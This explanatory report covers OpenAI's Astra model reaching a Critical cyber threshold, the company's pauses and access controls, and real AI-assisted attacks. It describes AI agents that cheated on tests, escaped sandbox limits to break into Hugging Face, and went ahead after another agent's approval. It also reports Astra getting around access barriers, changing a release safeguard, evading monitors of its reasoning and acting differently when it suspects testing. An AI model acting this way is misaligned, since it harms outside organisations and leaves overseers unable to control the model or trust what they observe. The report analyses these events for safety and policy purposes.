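OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but it judged Astra by the old version. Most of that version dated from 2023, according to Axios.

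A firmer rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access; then, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | A more limited way of running code, fairly soon afterwards |
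| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Work on Astra that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and many tasks involving Astra or hacking | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on products |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental training runs | The large run |

The Critical threshold was probably not the main reason for the two-week pause, which got the most attention. OpenAI later said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models attacked an outside company, and was a chance to secure OpenAI's training systems. A spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". But on 18 August, the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

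The threshold's effects are easier to see in the measures that applied only to Astra. From 7 August, OpenAI paused Astra work that failed the new requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also encrypted stored copies of the model and required a test of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the runs it covered.

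OpenAI can argue that it followed the halting rule. On 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it confirmed this on 1 September, it had set out stricter requirements and was applying them, so it had already met the condition for ending a halt. Letting compliant work continue was also safer than stopping everything, because some of that work tested Astra's safeguards and alignment. OpenAI gave priority to those tasks when it moved work into the more secure systems.

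The argument against this is that the framework calls for "extreme caution" with models forecast to become Critical as well as those that already are. A company that waits for confirmation before halting could finish much of the development first. Astra's training continued in part throughout August as its requirements developed. OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it told the public that Astra had crossed the threshold.

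Outsiders can't settle part of the disagreement. The system card's safeguards section publicly summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership used to approve the release. The full report might contain the detailed Critical standard that the framework calls for. OpenAI has a good reason to keep parts of the report private, since they could help attackers, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the standard came before the work it was supposed to govern.

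Axios suggested the partial pause could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

### Who can use Astra's full ability

Most Astra users get much less hacking help than the model gave in testing, because OpenAI ran the newer version of ExploitBench with the access that approved defenders get through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else uses Astra with restrictions that did not apply in that test.

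In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on systems whose owners had agreed to them, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Approved users still face limits. In a separate test of advanced requests outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

OpenAI first gave full access to an even smaller group of testers. According to Forlini, they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company planned to expand Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards could distinguish defence from attack. Individual members have to prove their identity and use stronger account security, because anyone who stole a member's login would otherwise get the same access.

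These restrictions fit a threat model in which the main change is who can carry out an attack. They work only if attackers can't bypass them. In a test with prompts designed to trick earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. As Forlini points out, it still complied with 8.5%. The test covered only the model's own refusals, and the public version also has filters and monitors.

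Four private companies also tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new tricks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which an ordinary criminal could not match. But thousands of users trying different tricks over several months might find something the search missed.

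On the day of release, OpenAI also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI still judged the model better behaved overall, but some of OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, so the finding weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on.

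### Testing by governments and other outsiders

On 7 August, OpenAI promised to have "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" test Astra's abilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had gone through its standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes. Britain's AISI also tested Astra before release, but its published findings are about whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions.

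The only outside results in the system card on how well Astra can hack come from Irregular, a private company. These results support the finding of a large increase in ability, but they also provide the most important evidence against a generous reading of "hardened". OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them. The government may have seen evidence that would settle how many critical systems Astra can break into, but no such evidence is public.

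### The complaint under California law

The sharpest public criticism after the release was about a different set of rules, California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring these rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who argues that a company may choose its own rules but has to "follow through" once it has set them. OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model, including Astra, since May. The California law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

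OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. On this account, the Critical rating and the published tests already serve the purpose of a tier.

OpenAI's omission of a tier for Astra matters more for loss of control than for hacking ability. The top cyber tier matches the Critical definition, so anyone can infer that Astra belongs in it. But the Preparedness Framework does not rate loss of control. OpenAI published many tests of Astra's behaviour, but a reader can't work out from them which tier the company would assign or which safeguards that tier would require.

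In February, Fortune (2026) reported a similar complaint from the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Astra was therefore the second model in seven months for which OpenAI assigned a new cyber level and a watchdog disputed whether the company had followed the applicable rules.

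## Have attackers who use AI done anything new?

OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating on tests. Real attacks so far suggest that AI amplifies known harms. People using AI have stolen data, extorted companies and disrupted part of the European Commission, but no attack made public by early December 2026 opened a new pathway to severe harm. AI has mainly let individual attackers try more targets more quickly, and it has probably lowered the skill required.

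### Two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its agent Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude looked for weak systems and helped break into networks. It also chose which files to take and used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

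Criminals were already extorting companies over stolen data before they had AI, but in this case one person seems to have done work that would normally take a team. The sums were small compared with those in the largest attacks. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, about 0.3% of what the Change Healthcare attack cost its owner.

The same report described a person who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's threat reports, warns companies that attackers once dismissed as low-risk may now be more dangerous than they look.

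Anthropic described a more ambitious case in November 2025. A group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

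People chose the targets, built the system that connected Claude to its tools and found a way round the model's safeguards, so the estimate of Claude's share of the work doesn't measure its share of the skill. But it does suggest that the same team could run five to ten times as many operations as before, if people still do 10–20% of the work and their time is the only limit.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other defenders to check, and that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools could already detect. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen.

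These doubts apply more strongly to the claim that the attack was nearly autonomous than to the claim that a capable group used Claude on many targets. Anthropic could read the group's instructions and Claude's replies, so it was better placed to describe what the model did than what happened inside the victims' networks.

### A zero-day that criminals built with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use it on many victims at once.

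That plan seems to have failed. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google caught the group before mass exploitation began. The criminals' own mistakes had probably also interfered with the exploit, and the tool's maker has since fixed the flaw. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals want to use AI this way and have had some success, but it is not an example of harm.

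It is also unclear how much of the work the AI did. Google did not identify the model, but did not think its own model, Gemini, was involved. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* is more careful than SiliconANGLE, writing that Google "believes" the criminals used AI. If an expert did most of the work and asked a chatbot for help, the AI provided a modest speed-up. The case is much more worrying if people with no experience of exploits gave a model a goal and got the exploit back.

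Even then, mass use of a zero-day by criminals would have a precedent. In 2023, the group Cl0p used one in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. AI could let many more groups carry out this existing kind of attack.

The same Google report covered groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia that were using AI to look for vulnerabilities. It also described malware that used Gemini while running, which is probably the closest thing in the record to a new technique. Malware has long received commands from a remote server, but a person usually wrote them. Malware that depends on a company's AI service has a weakness, since the company can close the account.

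### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

Much of the concern in the autumn was about ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. A user can describe a goal in ordinary language and leave AI agents to carry it out. Its developer published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing, in which an organisation lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses.

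Criminals and states soon used ARTEX on systems whose owners had not agreed to be tested. The FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dates the abuse to at least August and lists targets in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and several other industries. Some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access.

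Three hours is fast, but it is hard to say how much faster than before. The nine days at Change Healthcare covered the whole attack, so they are a poor comparison. Skilled criminals were already quick at some stages. The security company CrowdStrike found that they took an average of 48 minutes to move from their first foothold to another machine in 2024. Attackers without that experience probably gain the most from ARTEX.

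The FBI gives two examples of the damage. In one, attackers seeking money took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they compromised a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, and this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Some of the sign-ins to those systems may have failed, since a later printing of the alert, in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), calls them "attempted sign-ins". Either way, attackers had reached companies through their suppliers before, as with NotPetya.

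ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew the program on 8 October, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Copies and a paid version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Security researchers run some of these panels, so the count is a better measure of the program's popularity than of crime.

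The best-known victim is the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites reports that the attackers used ARTEX and that the Commission's personnel systems were down for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of the disruption, as happened at Colonial Pipeline.

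The Commission's spokesman confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it. According to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), he also declined to assess the attack's scale or say who was behind it. Investigators had found no sign of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, and he knew of no ransom demand.

### What British and American officials reported

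Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about programs like ARTEX. According to the agency's assessment, summarised by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, these programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly, adjust after each failure and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the hacking tools they use were already available to a typical attacker.

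The NCSC nevertheless describes the programs as an uplift in capability. Someone who has a full set of hacking tools but cannot use most of them gains a great deal from an agent that can.

The attacks do real damage, although the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it has seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some caused downtime and others left attackers with a foothold that a person or an agent could use later. A foothold may come to matter more than the downtime, because months can pass between a break-in and its effect, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. A count of this autumn's damage could therefore leave out harm from intrusions still in progress.

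The agency had sounded less certain at the start of the month. On 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and use old weaknesses on a huge scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that software makers were discovering and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, since AI-assisted attacks could have grown sharply from a low level while the total number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number discovered.

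On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning beyond ARTEX. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, which it counts as including government and law enforcement. The Trump administration has ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the term does not mean that the attackers had unusually powerful models.

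The FBI reported no power cuts, damaged equipment or deaths, although the term "critical infrastructure" can suggest them. The automated work it described ranged from studying a target to copying its data. It named no victims or culprits and did not say how many incidents there were. Skinner adds that CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which is too vague to compare with last year's number.

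### What Japan's numbers measure

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report leaks of personal data and has published counts. The table uses the unauthorised access figures from its official summary, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. The daily averages are calculated from the summary's monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day | Reports affecting more than 1 million people |
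|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate rose about fivefold between September and the first half of October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) puts the total since April at 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year. The regulator counts a person again each time their data leaks, so its total of about 260 million people affected is more than twice Japan's population.

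One attack can produce many reports, so a fivefold rise in reports does not mean a fivefold rise in attacks. If a company stores its customers' data with an outside service and somebody breaks into that service, both may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), from the news agency Jiji Press, describes a November attack on one information service that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If all of them reported it, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

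Attacks on such services have become more common. A private survey cited by Jiji counted fewer than 10 a month until the summer and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. Part of the jump in the regulator's figures may therefore come from a change in targets, which would make it weaker evidence of a rise in the number of attacks.

In other ways, the count is too low. It leaves out breaches that nobody has noticed and reports that go through other ministries, such as those from finance and telecoms companies. The October figures are also preliminary. For 197 of the 830 reports, the company did not yet know how many people the leak affected.

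The regulator's summary does not mention AI. The suggestion that the attackers used it comes from officials and journalists. On 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said this was possible, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). By 5 November, the office thought it was likely, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026).

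The timing fits, since ARTEX spread in August and September. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japan suffered so much because AI removed the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies from foreign criminals. This popular explanation is plausible for fraudulent emails in Japanese. But language can be only part of the explanation, because Britain never had such a barrier and also reported a rise over roughly the same period.

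### How would anyone know that AI was involved?

Investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI. In many incidents, the victim's records show what the attacker did but not whether a person or a model decided to do it. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes one case in which the use of AI was clear only because the attackers had left their AI software on a device Sophos could examine. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

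The evidence that attackers used AI varies a lot in quality. An AI developer that reads an attacker's conversations with its model has very good evidence, but it sees only its own customers, and no developer can watch attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. An investigator who finds ARTEX's traces in a victim's records also has a fairly strong case. An attacker's behaviour is weaker evidence. The FBI lists signs such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, which suggest an agent, but a good conventional program can also be fast.

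Statistics on attack methods are even weaker evidence. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. AI that finds and exploits flaws would raise that percentage, but so would a few badly flawed products in wide use or a drop in attackers' use of stolen passwords.

The number of recorded cases also depends on how victims investigate and report attacks. After the FBI published its description of ARTEX, more victims knew what to look for, so recorded cases would probably have risen even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. A company may also find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit that it left an old flaw unfixed for two years. But many victims never investigate closely enough to learn whether the attacker used AI, so some cases go unrecorded.

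The most important gap in the record is stealthy attacks. The NCSC says the current programs are noisy and easy to detect, and warns that later ones may not be. But defenders are most likely to notice noisy attacks, so the record is better evidence about careless attackers than about the best ones. A state group that used a strong model carefully, stole what it wanted and left would be missing from all of these reports.

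### Why this looks like amplification

The next table shows whether the main cases were new in four of the five senses used earlier. It omits the fifth, harm without human intent, because people seem to have chosen the targets or set the goal in every case.

| Case | Technique | Actor | Scale or speed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Old | One person doing the work of a team | Large for one person, but no record | Far below earlier attacks |
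| Espionage, 2025 | Old | No, since states could already do this | About 30 targets with little human work | Unknown, with few breaches |
| AI-built zero-day, May 2026 | A new flaw of a familiar type | Possibly, depending on the group's skill | Planned for mass use, but stopped | No known harm |
| ARTEX attacks, since August 2026 | Old | Probably, because it needs little expertise | Fast, with many targets at once | Stolen data and days of disruption |

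The attacks are new mostly in who carries them out and in how much work one attacker can do. This matches OpenAI's description of its High level. No single event in the table comes close to the threshold for severe harm. It is harder to tell whether the total harm per year has risen by a worrying amount, because none of the official warnings includes an estimate of what the autumn's attacks cost.

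The evidence that AI has enabled beginners to carry out attacks is weaker than the FBI's wording suggests. The bureau says that ARTEX "enables" people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations. This is plausible, because agents in the trials completed attacks that novices could not. But officials have identified very few of the attackers, and some of those using ARTEX work for states. Nobody has published how many were beginners.

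Attackers' aims have not visibly changed either. They still want money, data and secrets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, most of the extra ability will go into more theft and extortion. But a few people want mass casualties, and one such group could matter more than a thousand new extortionists.

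### Attackers have mostly used cheap models

Few attackers seem to have had full use of Astra or a model like it, so these cases provide little evidence of what such a model would allow. ARTEX can work with almost any language model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. But when researchers examined some attackers' installations, they mostly found Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of ability and price, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the task as security testing.

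The NCSC likewise attributes the rise largely to hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In 2025, it forecast that most groups outside the leading states would rely on commercial and open-source models, and that the most significant development would come from AI that helps find and exploit vulnerabilities. The first forecast has held up well, but the autumn's attackers mostly did not need the help described in the second, since old weaknesses were still open.

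Some of the resold access may have been to very good models, but a reseller's customers still have to get past the developer's safeguards. The 2025 espionage group used one of the best models of its time, but the best model of September 2025 was far weaker than the best models a year later.

On 1 December, it became clearer that AI models can do more than attackers have used them for. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which discussed what criminals might use next and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. A week earlier, the NCSC had posted about the tools criminals were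 already using and described the actual attacks as nothing new.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence because the record covers only the three months since Astra's restricted release. If criminals had been free to use Astra's full ability from the first day, and this had created a 10% chance each year of an attack that caused severe harm, there would still have been about a 97% chance of no such attack by early December.

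## Can a model cause cyber harm when no attacker is using it?

When criminals and states have attacked with AI, a person has chosen the target or at least set the goal. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face while looking for the answers, although nobody had told them to attack it.

When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it named two ways such a model could cause severe cyber harm. Attackers could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Such unauthorised actions could happen during development as well as after release. Checking customers' identities does not prevent them, because the only people running the model may be the developer's own staff.

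### What happened at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit known flaws. OpenAI ran it with its customer safeguards off, in an environment meant to have no internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI adds that it had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Astra was not involved, though a different model from the same family later broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

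Many copies of these models were working as agents on separate tasks. They got onto the internet, exchanged messages with one another and attacked outside systems, all of which exceeded the limits OpenAI had set.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took login credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, some of which they copied to public pages. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also broke into an application that another company's customer was running in the cloud.

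The incident could have been much worse if the agents had tampered with the models that other organisations download from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. The agents did modify one private code repository, but the change never reached a product.

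Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Neither company's account includes an estimate of the cost. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

### Why the models went after the answers

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

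Most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had also obtained by cheating. Some had read that the public version of ExploitGym checks whether a model used the assigned flaw, so they kept looking for a solution that would pass. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

It is harder to say whether the models recognised they were doing something wrong. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they might not have considered it cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI published a month later, makes this less likely for at least some of them. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal. Another held back for the same reason but continued after a different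 agent posted its approval, and others refused to take part.

### How long it took OpenAI to notice

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission during training |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it |
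| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service; OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents, without knowing which model they used |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own models might be responsible.

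OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter post it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer, since staff had already linked the June activity to the same test.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so this is an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be. In another retrospective test, the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's products reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

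Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the internal model by 25 July. It also paused some training of other models. It is now putting high-risk code in more isolated environments, with several independent barriers between the code and the internet. The earlier design depended too much on a shared service, which the agents compromised.

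Staff have clearer instructions too. After the most serious kind of alert, they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under the old practice, the staff on duty in June could look at the agents' activity and let it continue.

Other changes are meant to make models less likely to attack. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising when a task is broken and then stopping or asking for clarification. It is also teaching models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. If this training works, it deals with the cause more directly than a stronger barrier does, because a persistent model with an impossible task will otherwise keep looking for a way around the barrier.

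### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The AISI test that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating went wrong from 25 to 28 July, just after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts don't show which is more likely to take unauthorised actions.

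The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports that the attempts failed and caused no known real-world harm.

### Does Astra stay within its limits?

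After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would do something similar again. It gave them some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed the answer in a nearby system they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to get into the forbidden systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

Astra avoided the forbidden systems every time, even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned tasks. This is more impressive than if it had solved the tasks without needing those systems. But the test has only two such systems, both in the same kind of hacking exercise, and OpenAI acknowledges that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

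OpenAI's other tests support that caution. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during simulated office work, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but Astra did not always stop when it should have.

In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Astra's rate was about one flag for every 1,600 tasks, which is rare for any one user, but a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that prevented people from releasing unreviewed software. None of the examples OpenAI published was an attack on another organisation.

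AISI's results are less reassuring. It put Astra in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real systems. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra went outside the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs.

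A clear instruction therefore made a large difference, but someone has to think of giving it, and the people who ran the July tests did not expect their models to attack outside organisations. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out these unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's test gives the opposite ranking, with Astra performing much better than Sol. Both results could be right, because the tests present different opportunities for unauthorised actions. OpenAI may have made Astra much safer in situations like the Hugging Face incident without achieving the same improvement in others.

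Models can often tell when they are in a test, which also weakens both sets of results. Astra frequently wrote in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 12% figure is much less worrying. AISI is studying this, but notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then attacked real targets.

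Good behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

### Is this a new pathway?

The attack is arguably new because no person intended it. The desire for payment and the fear of retaliation restrain criminals and states, but they do not restrain an agent that is stuck on a task. Such an agent may choose a victim because the victim has something useful. Hugging Face could not have predicted this attack by asking who might want to harm it.

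Deterrence still has some effect on the developer, since a company that might face lawsuits, fines or a criminal investigation has good reason to contain its models. But the threat can only make the company more careful, which doesn't rule out mistakes.

The Morris worm of 1988 is the best-known precedent for unintended harm. Its creator, Robert Morris, meant it to spread quietly between computers, but it copied itself far more often than he had planned. An American court convicted him even though he had not meant to cause damage.

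The comparison with Morris's worm is good but incomplete. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and only the damage was an accident, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended even the entry. His worm could also use only the few methods he had written into it, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and picked a target themselves. There is much less precedent for software that selects a particular company and breaks into it than for software accidents in general.

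OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. In the same report, it says that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends familiar protections such as strong authentication and limited access. So the incident was new mainly because no human intended it, which is one of the five senses of "new" used earlier.

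The recorded damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so these events are not enough to establish a new pathway to it. The agents were trying to get test answers, and copying files does limited harm. On 4 July, they also crashed one of OpenAI's internal services just by overloading it, and the same accident in a system that hospitals depend on could hurt people. Severe harm would still require failures in a great many places at once, or in one place that nobody could repair quickly.

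The incident also does not fit well with OpenAI's thresholds. In July, the company had not placed any model at its Critical level. Its safeguards against a High model acting by itself were required only before large-scale internal use, and only a few staff used the research model.

Hacking skill alone is also a poor guide to this risk. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, yet Sol, not Astra, targeted the forbidden systems in OpenAI's own test.

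## How do defenders' use of AI and the spread of open-weight models change the risk?

A model's hacking ability can raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether attackers or defenders use it first. While testing GPT-5.5, OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody succeeded, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Several had probably been relying on the same flaw.

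A criminal who found that flaw first could have used it to attack Firefox users. Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find it, but a defender's discovery protects nobody until a fix is written, released and installed.

### From discovery to an installed fix

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes five steps for handling a security flaw in the Chrome browser. Someone finds the flaw, checks that it is real and serious, and writes a fix. Google then releases an update, and the user restarts the browser to apply it.

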